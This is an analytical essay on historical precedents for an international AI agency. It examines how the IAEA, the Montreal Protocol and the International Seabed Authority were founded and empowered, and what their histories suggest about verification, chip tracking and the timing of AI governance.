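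The Soviet Union was dismissive at first. In May 1954 the United States announced that it would go ahead anyway, and early the next year it began drafting a treaty with seven friendly countries, five of them chosen because they produced uranium. Chesterman and Hall recommend much the same tactic for AI. It worked quickly for the United States. The Soviet Union joined the talks in July 1955, and twelve countries finished the main draft in eight weeks in early 1956. A conference of 82 states approved the final text, called the Statute, in October 1956, and it entered into force on July 29, 1957.

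The Preparatory Commission, a provisional body of 18 states, operated between the agency's approval and its first general conference. It drew up a budget and a first work programme and chose most of the first governing board. Its staff worked until the small hours seven days a week, and the agency had a programme ready when it opened in October 1957. The commission had no power over anyone's reactors.

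SSI's *SPS International Agreements*, a study of the agreements that solar power satellites would need, cites the years from 1953 to 1957 as evidence that international organisations form slowly, but this was fast compared with what followed.

### Access in return for inspection

Under the Statute, a country could ask the agency for nuclear fuel, equipment and training. In return, it would promise not to use them for any military purpose and would let inspectors check. On paper, the inspectors had strong rights, including access at all times to all relevant places, data and people.

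The offer was attractive because governments expected a lot from nuclear energy. In 1954 the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission predicted electricity "too cheap to meter", and a UN conference in Geneva the next year drew about 1,500 delegates. Poorer countries hoped nuclear energy would bring prosperity quickly. India still objected to the terms. Its delegate, the physicist Homi Bhabha, complained that the board could dominate any country that accepted the agency's help.

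A country that did not ask the International Atomic Energy Agency for help only had to pay its membership fee. It did not have to accept inspectors or put conditions on its own nuclear exports. Most countries had no need to ask, because the superpowers were competing to supply them directly. By the end of 1959, the United States had signed nuclear cooperation agreements with 42 countries.

The fuel bank failed too. The United States pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the kind used in bombs and reactor fuel, while the Soviet Union offered 50 and Britain 20. Fischer recalls in *Looking back* that Eisenhower had four main tasks in mind for the agency, and that none of them looked likely to happen soon when it opened.

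The bargain was also inherently dangerous because it spread the knowledge it was supposed to control. Molotov warned the Americans of this in 1954. According to Fischer, a US official had to explain to the secretary of state that Molotov understood the technology better than the secretary did. When the Soviets asked how the United States would stop the spread of bomb material, the Americans could say only that "ways could be found". In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

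### From one research reactor to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1959 the agency first applied its controls, known as safeguards, to a small Japanese research reactor and its fuel. General rules followed in 1961, but only for reactors below a certain size. Inspectors normally had to give at least a week's notice and list their names and the items they wanted to see. The host government could reject an inspector and choose the route the others took.

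Western Europe was building the largest nuclear industry outside the superpowers. In 1958 the United States agreed to let Euratom, the nuclear organisation of six European countries, inspect its own members. The IAEA's first director general, himself an American, protested to Eisenhower without success, and the agency's inspectors did not get into most of Western Europe for another twenty years.

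Prospects for safeguards improved in 1963, when the Soviet Union stopped opposing them. The Cuban missile crisis had brought the superpowers closer on arms control, and Moscow was worried about West Germany's growing nuclear programme. The United States began to insist on IAEA inspection in its new supply agreements. Almost all its partners objected strenuously, but they still needed American fuel. Even so, by June 1970 the agency's safeguards agreements covered only ten of the world's roughly eighty power reactors.

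Governments approved the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and it entered into force on March 5, 1970. The treaty widened the bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire any and to place all their peaceful nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, including material they had produced themselves. In return, they could use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. The five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them for the time being, but promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

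Inspection under the treaty worked much like an audit. A nuclear plant was divided into areas, and the operator recorded how much material entered, left and remained in each. Inspectors made their own measurements and compared them with the operator's records. They wanted to notice in time if a country had removed a "significant quantity", roughly enough for a first bomb. The agency set this at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

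The method depends on accurate measurements. In a 1967 trial at a plant in New York State that processed used fuel, ten inspectors accounted for all but 0.3% of the material. At a plant handling three tonnes of plutonium a year, even that small an error would leave 9 kilograms a year unaccounted for, more than enough for a bomb.

The treaty left large gaps. It did not bind countries that refused to join, such as India, Israel and Pakistan. Members could withdraw nuclear material from inspection to power submarines. West Germany, Italy, Japan and others did not ratify the treaty until they had negotiated special terms, and their agreements with the agency took effect only in 1977. Most importantly, routine inspections covered only the material a country had declared, and only at points in each plant agreed in advance.

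### Iraq's secret programme and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had joined the treaty, and inspectors visited its declared reactors about twice a year. They correctly found that no declared material was missing. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly pursuing three methods of enriching uranium for bombs. Some of the work took place at the same research centre the inspectors visited, behind a high bank of earth.

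The outside world learned how large the programme was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The Security Council then gave the agency extraordinary powers, including the right to move freely without notice. By September 1994 its inspectors had made 634 visits to 151 sites. A group of weapon designers from four nuclear powers judged that Iraq had still been at least three years from a first crude bomb. The head of a parallel UN commission had estimated that Iraq could have had enough material for one within 12 to 18 months.

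The agency already had the formal power to demand a "special inspection" of an undeclared site, but it first tried to use it in 1993, in North Korea. Chemical analysis had shown that the country must have separated plutonium more often than it admitted, and American satellite pictures showed two buildings that looked like stores for nuclear waste. North Korea refused entry and announced that it would leave the treaty. The Security Council merely invited it to comply. The United States then negotiated a freeze on the country's nuclear program in return for oil and two new reactors, but the deal put off the disputed inspections for years. The agency could detect a false declaration but could do little about it, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

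In May 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, which countries can add to their existing agreements with the agency. It gives inspectors more information and access to any building on a nuclear site, as well as to factories that make parts for enrichment plants. This made checking whether a country had declared everything part of the agency's normal work. But the board's vote alone gave inspectors no new access, because each government had to accept the protocol first.

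### How early the agency came

The reactor numbers here are approximate.

| Date | States with nuclear weapons | Power reactors | What the agency could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1946, Baruch Plan | 1 | None | Did not exist |
| December 1953, Atoms for Peace | 3 | None | Did not exist |
| October 1956 to July 1957, Statute approved and in force | 3 | A handful | Inspect where a country asked for help or for inspection |
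| March 1970, Non-Proliferation Treaty in force | 5, and probably Israel | 80 | Check all declared material in treaty members without nuclear weapons |
| 1991, discovery of Iraq's programme | 5, plus Israel, India and Pakistan with weapons or the means to make them | Over 400 | The same, with an unused right to special inspections |
| May 1997, Additional Protocol approved | The same | Over 430 | Look more widely for undeclared activity, where a country accepts the protocol |

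The IAEA was founded about 3 years and 8 months after Eisenhower's speech, and 11 years and 1 month after Baruch's. The shorter figure is fairer to the IAEA, because Baruch proposed a much more powerful organisation that was never created. The IAEA's founding is therefore little evidence that an AI agency with powers like those Baruch proposed could be set up as quickly.

The IAEA's empowering time (how long it took to gain effective control) depends on what counts as effective. For control of declared material, a reasonable date is 1970, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force, about 12 years and 7 months after the agency was founded. A stricter standard might put it at 1977, when inspection agreements with the large economies without nuclear weapons took effect. For control of secret programmes, the earliest date is 1997, the year of the Additional Protocol, almost 40 years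 after the founding. Maas cites the 1970 and 1997 milestones as a reason to consider using existing institutions instead of founding new ones.

The agency was created very early in the history of civilian nuclear power, when there were only a few reactors. It was still weak when there were eighty, and it gained its widest powers when there were more than four hundred. By then countries such as France depended heavily on nuclear electricity, yet governments accepted stricter inspection than they had in the 1950s. This is limited evidence that a technology can still be regulated after countries come to depend on it, because inspectors only wanted to look at the reactors and nobody had to switch one off.

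The IAEA came too late for nuclear weapons, and an earlier start would hardly have helped. Preventing a second country from getting the bomb would have required an empowered agency before 1949. At the pace at which the IAEA was founded and then, by 1970, empowered, work would have had to start by about 1933, more than five years before anyone had split the uranium atom. None of the five recognised nuclear powers has since given up its weapons.

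A more modest goal was to keep the number of nuclear powers from growing into the dozens. That has succeeded so far, though it is hard to say how much credit the agency deserves. Fischer estimated in 1997 that 40 to 50 countries had the technical ability to make a simple bomb, and thought that most held back for political reasons, such as an ally's protection. Inspections help these countries reassure their neighbours, but don't explain why they chose not to build a bomb in the first place.

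### Could chips play the part of uranium?

Nuclear inspection works because removing plutonium from a plant leaves less of it there. If someone takes 8 kilograms, a careful audit can show that it is missing. Copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so an inspector could count the files in a data centre every day without detecting that a spy had copied one.

Nuclear work also leaves physical traces. In North Korea, the agency analyzed samples and found that the official account was false, and in Iraq it tested rivers and lakes for signs of undeclared nuclear plants. A finished AI model releases nothing into the environment that an inspector could detect.

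Supporters of an "IAEA for AI" reply that inspectors should track the chips instead. Like uranium, advanced chips are physical objects that can be counted, and Belfield's design depends on only a few companies being able to make them. An agency could register each chip at the factory, follow it to a data centre and check periodically that it was still there. This would be fairly close to nuclear accounting, and easier in one respect, because chips come in whole units rather than as a liquid or powder that has to be measured.

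This is a good reply, but it has weaknesses. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes slowly, although critics have long said that the agency's figure of 8 kilograms is too high. But the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls every year, so an AI agency would have to keep lowering its threshold and adding smaller data centres to its list.

Counting chips also doesn't show how they are used. The same chips can run a permitted weather model in the morning and train a forbidden AI system at night. The IAEA has faced a similar problem with reactors. When Israel bombed an Iraqi research reactor in 1981, it claimed that Iraq had planned to make plutonium there secretly between inspections. The agency's head of safeguards replied that the equipment would have been easy to see, and that the agency had planned to install cameras and visit more often. Inspectors can therefore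 monitor use as well as possession. In a reactor they can look for bulky equipment, but in a data centre they would need trustworthy ways to check the computation itself without exposing the owner's secrets.

The concentration of chip production may not last, either. The American attempt to corner the uranium market worked for several years, until South Africa sold France a large amount in 1963 without requiring inspections. Control over supply was still useful while it lasted, because dependence on American fuel made reluctant countries accept IAEA inspectors in the 1960s. For chips to serve the same purpose, governments would have to strike the bargain while a few countries still control the supply. This is a better reason to act soon than the claim that AI will soon be everywhere.

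The bargain for AI is less clear. In the 1950s most countries could not get a reactor without foreign help. Today anyone can use a chatbot or download an open model without their government signing an agreement. Access to large numbers of advanced chips might still attract countries that want to train their own models, but it would also help them become the kind of developers the agency would be meant to monitor.

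In October 2026, Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy called an AI version of the IAEA unlikely, in comments to a Russian news site (Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026)). He considers verification of a comprehensive ban practically impossible, because the most advanced work may be secret and because AI has huge numbers of users, spreads quickly and can be built into many kinds of system. The number of users is a serious problem for an agency that wants to control how people use AI, but much less so for one that only monitors large training runs. Secrecy is the stronger objection, since Iraq hid a programme that employed thousands of people from inspectors who were visiting the same site. Maas, who is more open to new institutions, also notes that this kind of agency would need intensely intrusive oversight.

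Kozyulin also mentions the attitude of the Pentagon, which may be the hardest problem for the comparison with the IAEA. The IAEA's inspectors mainly check countries that have agreed not to build nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers have opened some civilian plants to them, the Soviet Union in 1985 and China in 1989, but not their weapons programmes. An AI agency that copied this arrangement would have the least authority in the United States and China, where the leading AI developers are based.

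## The ozone treaties, which controlled chemicals already in use everywhere

The ozone treaties made industry stop producing a family of chemicals that hundreds of millions of refrigerators needed. Governments agreed on the first binding cuts almost sixty years after chemists had invented the chemicals. This was a much greater demand than the nuclear inspections of the 1990s, which only checked reactors that went on running. The treaties are evidence against the view that a technology can't be regulated once it is widely used.

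### What people used CFCs for

Chemists at General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in 1928 as a safe replacement for refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household when a pipe leaked. CFCs don't burn and are barely toxic. By the mid-1980s they cooled food and cars, propelled hair spray, blew the bubbles in foam insulation and cleaned circuit boards. Cooling, aerosols, foams and solvents each accounted for very roughly a quarter of CFC use.

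World consumption of these chemicals in 1986 was about 1.1 million tonnes, weighted by the damage each compound does to ozone. The United States alone had around 100 million refrigerators, and American industry valued its CFC-dependent equipment at well over $100 billion. Most owners didn't know what chemical the pipes held, so CFCs were ambient in much the way people now predict AI will be. They were also locked in, because a refrigerator built for one gas usually won't run properly on another.

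### From a warning to a ban, 1974 to 1996

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a short paper in *Nature* about where all this gas ended up. CFCs are so stable that nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom breaks up an ozone molecule, comes out of the reaction unchanged and destroys another, many thousands of times. Ozone absorbs the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, so losing it would harm people everywhere. This was still a prediction, and nobody had yet measured any loss.

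Some governments acted on the prediction anyway. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. The European Community only trimmed aerosol use and capped production capacity. CFCs were easiest to replace in sprays because cheap hydrocarbon gases worked nearly as well. World output of the two main CFCs fell by about a quarter between 1974 and 1982, then rose again as other uses grew.

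International talks moved slowly. A UN Environment Programme (UNEP) conference adopted a plan of action in 1977, and UNEP launched treaty negotiations in 1981, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). They led to the Vienna Convention of March 1985, which committed its members to cooperate on research and monitoring but did not require any cuts.

Two months later, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. Governments began negotiating binding limits in December 1986 and approved the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987. Research aircraft were flying into the ozone hole that same month to find its cause, and the decisive evidence that CFCs were to blame came after governments had signed. Even without that proof, the hole probably made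 them more willing to sign.

The protocol entered into force in January 1989, and its members soon tightened it:

| Meeting | CFC limit for rich countries | CFC limit for poorer countries |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Half the 1986 level from mid-1998 | The same, ten years later |
| London, 1990 | None from 2000 | None from 2010 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | None from 1996 | None from 2010 |

Governments allowed a few exceptions, such as asthma inhalers. Later decisions covered HCFCs, the milder substitutes, which are due to be phased out almost completely by 2030.

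Founding the ozone regime took about eight years, if the 1981 talks count as the first formal proposal. Empowering it was much quicker. The first limit, a freeze at 1986 levels, applied six months after the protocol entered into force, and rich countries had ended nearly all production within seven years.

The delay still did harm. Twenty-one years passed between the *Nature* paper and the rich countries' ban. Governments were able to regulate even then, but they could not remove the CFCs that factories had already released, and one of the main CFCs stays in the atmosphere for about a century. Supporters of acting quickly on AI can fairly cite this harm.

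### How governments kept tightening the rules

The method that began in Vienna is now called framework and protocol. Governments first sign a general treaty that sets up regular meetings and shared research but requires little else of them. They then add protocols with real obligations as the evidence improves. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), the legal scholar Jianyun Huang recommends the same sequence for a world AI organisation, so that obligations can grow as governments come to agree. The method does not guarantee success. Governments also used it for climate change, with a framework convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but emissions kept rising.

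The Montreal Protocol also had a fast way to change its limits. Normally a change to a treaty binds only the countries that ratify it. Under the protocol, members can "adjust" the limits on any chemical already listed, and the new limits then bind every member automatically. A two-thirds majority can make an adjustment over the objections of the rest, although the members have always agreed without a vote. The adjustments of June 1990 took effect in March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). But adding a new chemical requires ratification, which takes far longer. The Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added a group of greenhouse gases called HFCs, had 173 ratifications by July 2026, compared with 197 for each of the older amendments.

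An AI treaty could use the same procedure. If members agreed in advance to treat changes to a computing threshold for training runs as adjustments, they could lower the threshold within months as algorithms improved. The procedure would help much less with an unforeseen kind of system, which would need an amendment.

Trade rules penalized countries that stayed outside. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year, and later stopped importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out to profit from CFCs would lose export markets, and would lose more of them as more countries joined. Belfield's proposal to bar countries without certified AI regulation from importing advanced chips works on the same principle. Members can also restrict trade with a fellow member. In November 2025 they suspended North Korea's right to trade HCFCs with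 other members, the first such suspension, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

Trade threats alone would have looked like rich countries denying poorer ones the chemicals they had benefited from themselves. The treaties therefore gave poorer countries a grace period, in which they could even increase their use of the chemicals, and from 1990 a Multilateral Fund that pays the extra cost of switching to substitutes. The fund's first budget was $160 million over three years, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

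Expert panels advise the members on what is possible. One reviews the atmospheric science at least every four years. Another, made up largely of engineers, reports on which uses of a chemical are no longer necessary to industry. Many of these engineers come from the industries concerned, and this mattered a great deal because, when a manufacturer called a deadline impossible, a government could ask other manufacturers' engineers whether that was true.

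### The ozone layer today

Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the small UN office that serves the treaties. The air is recovering much more slowly than industry changed. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that these substances have declined by roughly a third above Antarctica since about 2000, relative to their levels before the hole appeared.

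The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. An executive summary of the next edition is out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was one of the least severe in over two decades (WMO, 2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, attributes its size to unusually strong polar winds. A NASA scientist estimated that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if chemical levels had been the same as in 2000. NOAA's scientists still expect recovery later this century.

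A loophole in the Montreal Protocol may delay the ozone layer's recovery. The protocol exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) find in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that these leaks are slowing recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that the leaks and space debris together could delay it by up to a decade.

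HFCs are another unintended result. They spread as replacements for the banned chemicals and turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. CFCs had likewise been adopted as a safe replacement for ammonia. Both times, industry built its equipment around the new gas before governments understood the problem, as the first half of the Collingridge dilemma would predict. But for HFCs, a treaty with working institutions already existed, and its members added them to the list of controlled chemicals. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

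### Why it worked so late, and whether AI is similar

The protocol limits how much of a chemical countries produce and import, so nobody had to give up a refrigerator. Existing machines could run until they wore out, on recycled gas if necessary. In July 2026, delegates were still discussing a fire-extinguishing gas used in aircraft that rich countries stopped making in 1994. People depended on refrigeration, which was possible without CFCs, so the treaty could remove a widely used chemical without taking away what it did for anyone.

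This makes the ozone case weaker evidence about AI in general than it first appears. A hospital that runs on AI depends on the AI itself. The ozone precedent fits rules that would change how developers build or test a system while leaving users with something that does the same job, but it hardly fits rules that would leave them with no substitute. An old AI model can also run indefinitely, whereas an old refrigerator eventually leaks and breaks.

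Fewer substitutes for CFCs were available in 1987 than people now tend to remember. Hydrocarbons had replaced CFCs in sprays, but industry had no finished alternative for car air conditioners and circuit boards. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and stepped it up again when a treaty began to look possible. Electronics firms that had thought CFC solvents irreplaceable found that they could clean circuit boards with water or a compound from orange peel, or change the soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning. A credible deadline prompted industry to develop many of the substitutes. Governments could hope that a deadline would have a similar effect on AI safety techniques, but chemists in 1987 knew what properties they were looking for, while nobody yet has an agreed test for an AI system that is safe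 at any level of ability.

A couple of dozen companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and DuPont made about a quarter, so governments had few factories to watch. Frontier AI looks similar. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, observes that a small number of private companies decide what to build, how quickly and with what safeguards. But CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company could expect to sell the replacements, whereas advanced AI is the whole business of OpenAI or Anthropic. The many firms that build AI into their own products are more like refrigerator makers, whom governments could reach by controlling the supply of CFCs. Open models make it much harder to control the supply of AI in this way.

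Scientists could also measure the harm as a single number, from the ground or by satellite, and it affected everyone. No government believed that a lead in CFCs would help it win a war. Some harms from AI are easy to count, such as injuries from driverless cars, but the ones that most worry supporters of a strong office have not happened yet, and governments disagree about how likely they are. Molina and Rowland also warned of harm that had not happened yet, and their warning was enough to bring about national bans on CFCs in spray cans. But a treaty with limits came only thirteen years after the warning, once scientists had discovered the ozone hole.

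Chesterman argues that major changes to global institutions need a crisis, and mentions the Montreal Protocol as a case where swift action was possible. That action was swift only from 1985 onwards. Chesterman sees AI as a fast-moving challenge with no consensus and even less willingness to coordinate than on climate change.

American leadership may be the condition that AI most clearly lacks. The United States was the largest producer of CFCs, and it entered the talks of 1986 asking for cuts of up to 95%. Its motives were partly commercial. American firms had already lost the spray-can market to regulation, Congress was threatening to act alone, and companies preferred a rule that also bound their European competitors. Strict national rules had thus given industry a reason to want a treaty. In July 2026, Huang saw no US federal framework for AI coming soon. Since then the Democrats have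 won both houses of Congress, and Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged strong AI legislation much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it. If such a law passed, American AI companies might come to want a treaty that also bound their foreign competitors, as DuPont did.

### A strong treaty with a very small office

Hardly any of this required a powerful central office. The Ozone Secretariat in Nairobi has about twenty staff, who organise meetings and collect the figures that governments report. They do no licensing or inspection. National governments set quotas for companies and stop illegal shipments at the border. A separate committee runs the Multilateral Fund, and three UN agencies and the World Bank carry out most of its projects, as WMO's *Expanding the Watch* explains. The treaty covers a list of substances, initially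 eight, and the secretariat has no general mandate over chemicals.

Governments that want to control a few specific things about AI could copy this and skip the general office, but they would need a way to check what each country reports. For the ozone treaties, measurements of the atmosphere largely do this. In 2018 scientists noticed that levels of one banned CFC were falling more slowly than expected, and other researchers traced much of the new gas to eastern China. Emissions dropped again soon afterwards. Secret AI training leaves no such trace, so somebody would have to employ inspectors or monitor the chips.

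Even for ozone, the light arrangement is under strain. Measured emissions of HFC-23, an especially potent greenhouse gas, exceed what countries report. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the members asked for more analysis but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations or on stronger measures against illegal trade, according to the Ozone Secretariat. They gave the Multilateral Fund $695 million for 2027 to 2029, nearly half of it left over from earlier years. The treaty's experts had estimated that the fund needed $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), though several donors thought such estimates too high. On current trends, the secretariat's cash will fall below its required reserve by 2031, and its head warned in July that it could then no longer serve the treaty.

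## Deep-sea mining and an authority set up before the industry existed

Governments regulated CFCs almost sixty years after chemists invented them, but they set up an authority for deep-sea mining before the industry existed. They created the International Seabed Authority in 1994 to control mining on the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction, and at the end of 2026 nobody is mining there commercially. Of the six cases, this is the closest to what supporters of an early AI office recommend. Even with the early start, founding the Authority took 27 years, and governments had to rewrite its main rules before it opened.

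### Pardo's speech and the forecasts behind the first rules

Companies are most interested in nodules, potato-shaped lumps containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese that lie on the seabed several kilometres down. The best-known field, the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, is in the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico.

On November 1, 1967, Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, told a General Assembly committee that technically advanced countries would soon divide the ocean floor among themselves and put weapons on it. He proposed a treaty that would make the seabed the "common heritage of mankind" and create an international agency to control all activity there. He estimated that an agency created in 1970 could have an income of $6 billion a year by 1975 and spend at least $5 billion of it on poor countries. His estimate assumed that coastal states would keep only a narrow strip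 of seabed, but the eventual treaty gave them the resources out to 200 nautical miles, including most of the offshore oil and gas.

In December 1970 the UN General Assembly declared the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. The United States voted in favour. Turning that principle into rules took another twelve years.

Most negotiators expected metals to become scarcer and more expensive, and companies to be mining nodules by the 1980s. Both forecasts looked reasonable. Oil prices had quadrupled, and cobalt prices soared in 1978 after rebels invaded a mining region of Zaire. That same year, a group of Western companies lifted several hundred tonnes of nodules from a depth of about five kilometres. The *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, a huge ship supposedly built to mine nodules, also encouraged expectations of mining, but it was really a cover for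 the CIA's attempt in 1974 to raise a sunken Soviet submarine.

If seabed mining was about to make a few rich countries richer and ruin copper and nickel producers on land, it made sense to ration it and share the profits. The Law of the Sea Convention of 1982 did both. It provided for a Seabed Authority with a mining company of its own, called the Enterprise. Any company that wanted a site had to survey an area big enough for two mines, and the Authority would keep half of it for the Enterprise or for developing countries. That arrangement still exists, but governments later dropped or changed most of the other rules that companies disliked:

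| Subject | Rule in the 1982 convention | After the 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Limits tied to growth in world demand for nickel | No limits |
| Technology | Miners had to sell their technology to the Enterprise if it could not buy it elsewhere | No compulsory sales |
| The Enterprise | Member states had to finance its first mine | No duty to finance it; it starts with joint ventures |
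| Fees | $1 million a year from the start of a contract | An annual fee only once commercial production begins |
| Voting in the governing council | Large majorities or consensus | Groups of states, such as the main consumers or investors, can block a decision |

The forecasts had failed long before 1994. By 1993, copper and nickel prices, adjusted for inflation, were roughly half their 1974 levels or less. Demand had grown slowly, and companies had found plenty of ore on land. Lifting nodules also proved harder and more expensive than its promoters had hoped, and most of the companies lost interest. The convention included a detailed formula for limiting the industry's output, but the industry had not produced anything.

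It is still unclear whether the nodules are worth mining. The Congressional Research Service's *Seabed Mining in Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, cites estimates that the Clarion-Clipperton Zone holds more nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese than all known deposits on land, but says nobody knows how much of these metals companies could recover profitably.

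### The American refusal and the 1994 rewrite

The conference approved the convention in April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with the United States voting against. In July President Reagan announced that he would not sign it because of the mining rules. Britain and West Germany did not sign either. A 1980 law already let the United States license American companies to mine the international seabed. Congress had meant the law as a stopgap until there was a treaty. In 1984 the US ocean agency, NOAA, licensed companies to explore four sites.

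The convention needed sixty ratifications to enter into force and did not get the sixtieth until November 1993. Nearly all sixty came from developing countries, so the Authority was about to open without the governments that could pay for it or the companies that might mine. In 1990, the UN secretary-general had started informal talks to rescue it, which led to the agreement of July 1994 that overrode the disputed rules. The convention entered into force on November 16, 1994, and the Authority came into existence the same day. Germany, Japan, France and Britain had all joined by 1997.

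In the United States, President Clinton sent the package to the Senate in October 1994, but the Senate has never approved it. Some members of Congress object to letting any international organisation regulate a commercial activity and distribute the revenue, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### A mining code that is still unfinished

The Authority started well enough. It adopted rules on exploring for nodules in 2000 and signed its first contracts the next year, so its empowering time for exploration was about seven years. It has since issued 31 exploration contracts to companies and governments and closed some areas to mining to protect wildlife.

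The Authority has yet to finish its rules for mining, which it began drafting in 2014 and planned to complete by 2020. In 2021 the Pacific island state of Nauru, which sponsors a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, invoked a clause in the 1994 agreement that gave the Authority two years to complete the rules. It missed that deadline in 2023 and another in 2025. TerraDaily reported that the council had got through 55 of 107 proposed rules by March 2025. The talks will continue into 2027, according to RIFS's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026), a commentary by researchers in Potsdam who follow them.

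Some of the delay comes from the difficulty of regulating something nobody has done, which is the first half of the Collingridge dilemma. IISD's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), on the latest session, describes delegates debating how large a trial a company should run before full production, and who could order it to stop in an emergency. A tracked vehicle would suck up nodules along with mud, which would drift away in clouds. Scientists don't know how far the damage would spread or whether the animals would recover.

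But some governments are also in no hurry. The number of countries that want a moratorium or precautionary pause rose from 12 in 2022 to 46 in July 2026. For them, an unfinished code is nearly as good as a ban. Japan and Nauru complained about the delay. Exploration companies have spent much less than they planned and blame the missing rules.

The money Pardo hoped for has not appeared either. The Enterprise has an interim director and a two-year budget of $794,500. At the July session, the campaign group Oceans North cited a consultants' finding that the Authority would have no money left to share out if it compensated countries for the harm to their mines on land.

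### The United States goes around the Authority

In April 2025 President Trump ordered NOAA to speed up licences under the 1980 law. The Metals Company applied within days. It had complained that the Authority had "neither the Mining Code nor the willingness to engage with their commercial contractors". In January 2026 NOAA began letting companies apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together. NOAA had reportedly received more than ten applications by then.

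Companies have quickly claimed a lot of seabed. The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026) reports that the areas they have sought or obtained from the United States in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone are about half as large as those the Authority has set aside for mining there over 25 years. Some of the claims overlap with areas under contract with the Authority. African governments say about 80,000 square kilometres overlap with areas reserved for the Enterprise.

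No company has permission to mine yet. NOAA certified The Metals Company's exploration application, a step that comes before a licence, and two conservation groups sued over it in September (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). The company expects a decision on its licence and permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). In November the US government awarded its first exploration leases for deep-sea mining in American waters, where the Authority has no jurisdiction (Tomassoni, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, 2026).

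Most other governments have sided with the Authority. At the July session, the members unanimously backed its exclusive right to regulate mining on the international seabed. France called mining outside the Authority illegal, and Russia urged the United States to join. Members also discussed asking an international court for an opinion. The American delegation replied that the mining rules are a contract among the countries that signed up to them, and that all other countries keep the older freedom of the high seas. It added that long delays and broad moratoriums also carry risks.

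The Authority has opened an inquiry into attempts to bypass it, which has led two subsidiaries of The Metals Company to sue it over how it handled possible breaches of their contracts. These are the first contentious cases brought before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026).

The United States may have less freedom to mine the deep seabed than it claims. Mathlouthi (2026) argues in *The plume carries no flag* that customary law, which binds countries whether or not they have joined a treaty, still obliges the United States to prevent pollution and to study the effects of mining beforehand. Clouds of mud from mining can drift outside the licensed area.

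### Was it a mistake to start early?

Critics can say that governments wrote bad rules for an industry that did not yet exist and drove away the country that mattered most. They are right about the rules. Governments based the production limits and compulsory technology sales on forecasts that turned out to be wrong. Starting early also made it easier to ask for too much, because no government had figures from a working mine to use as counterevidence.

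The second half of the argument is less convincing. Developing countries had a large majority at the conference and wanted a bigger share of the world economy, so they would probably have made similar demands ten years later. The 1994 agreement then removed most of what the industrial countries had objected to, and nearly all of them joined. Bad rules explain why the United States stayed out in 1982, but not why it is still out. If it objects to any international body that regulates business, it would object just as much to an AI office with real powers, whenever that office was created. The United States has also stayed out of the new China-led AI organisation.

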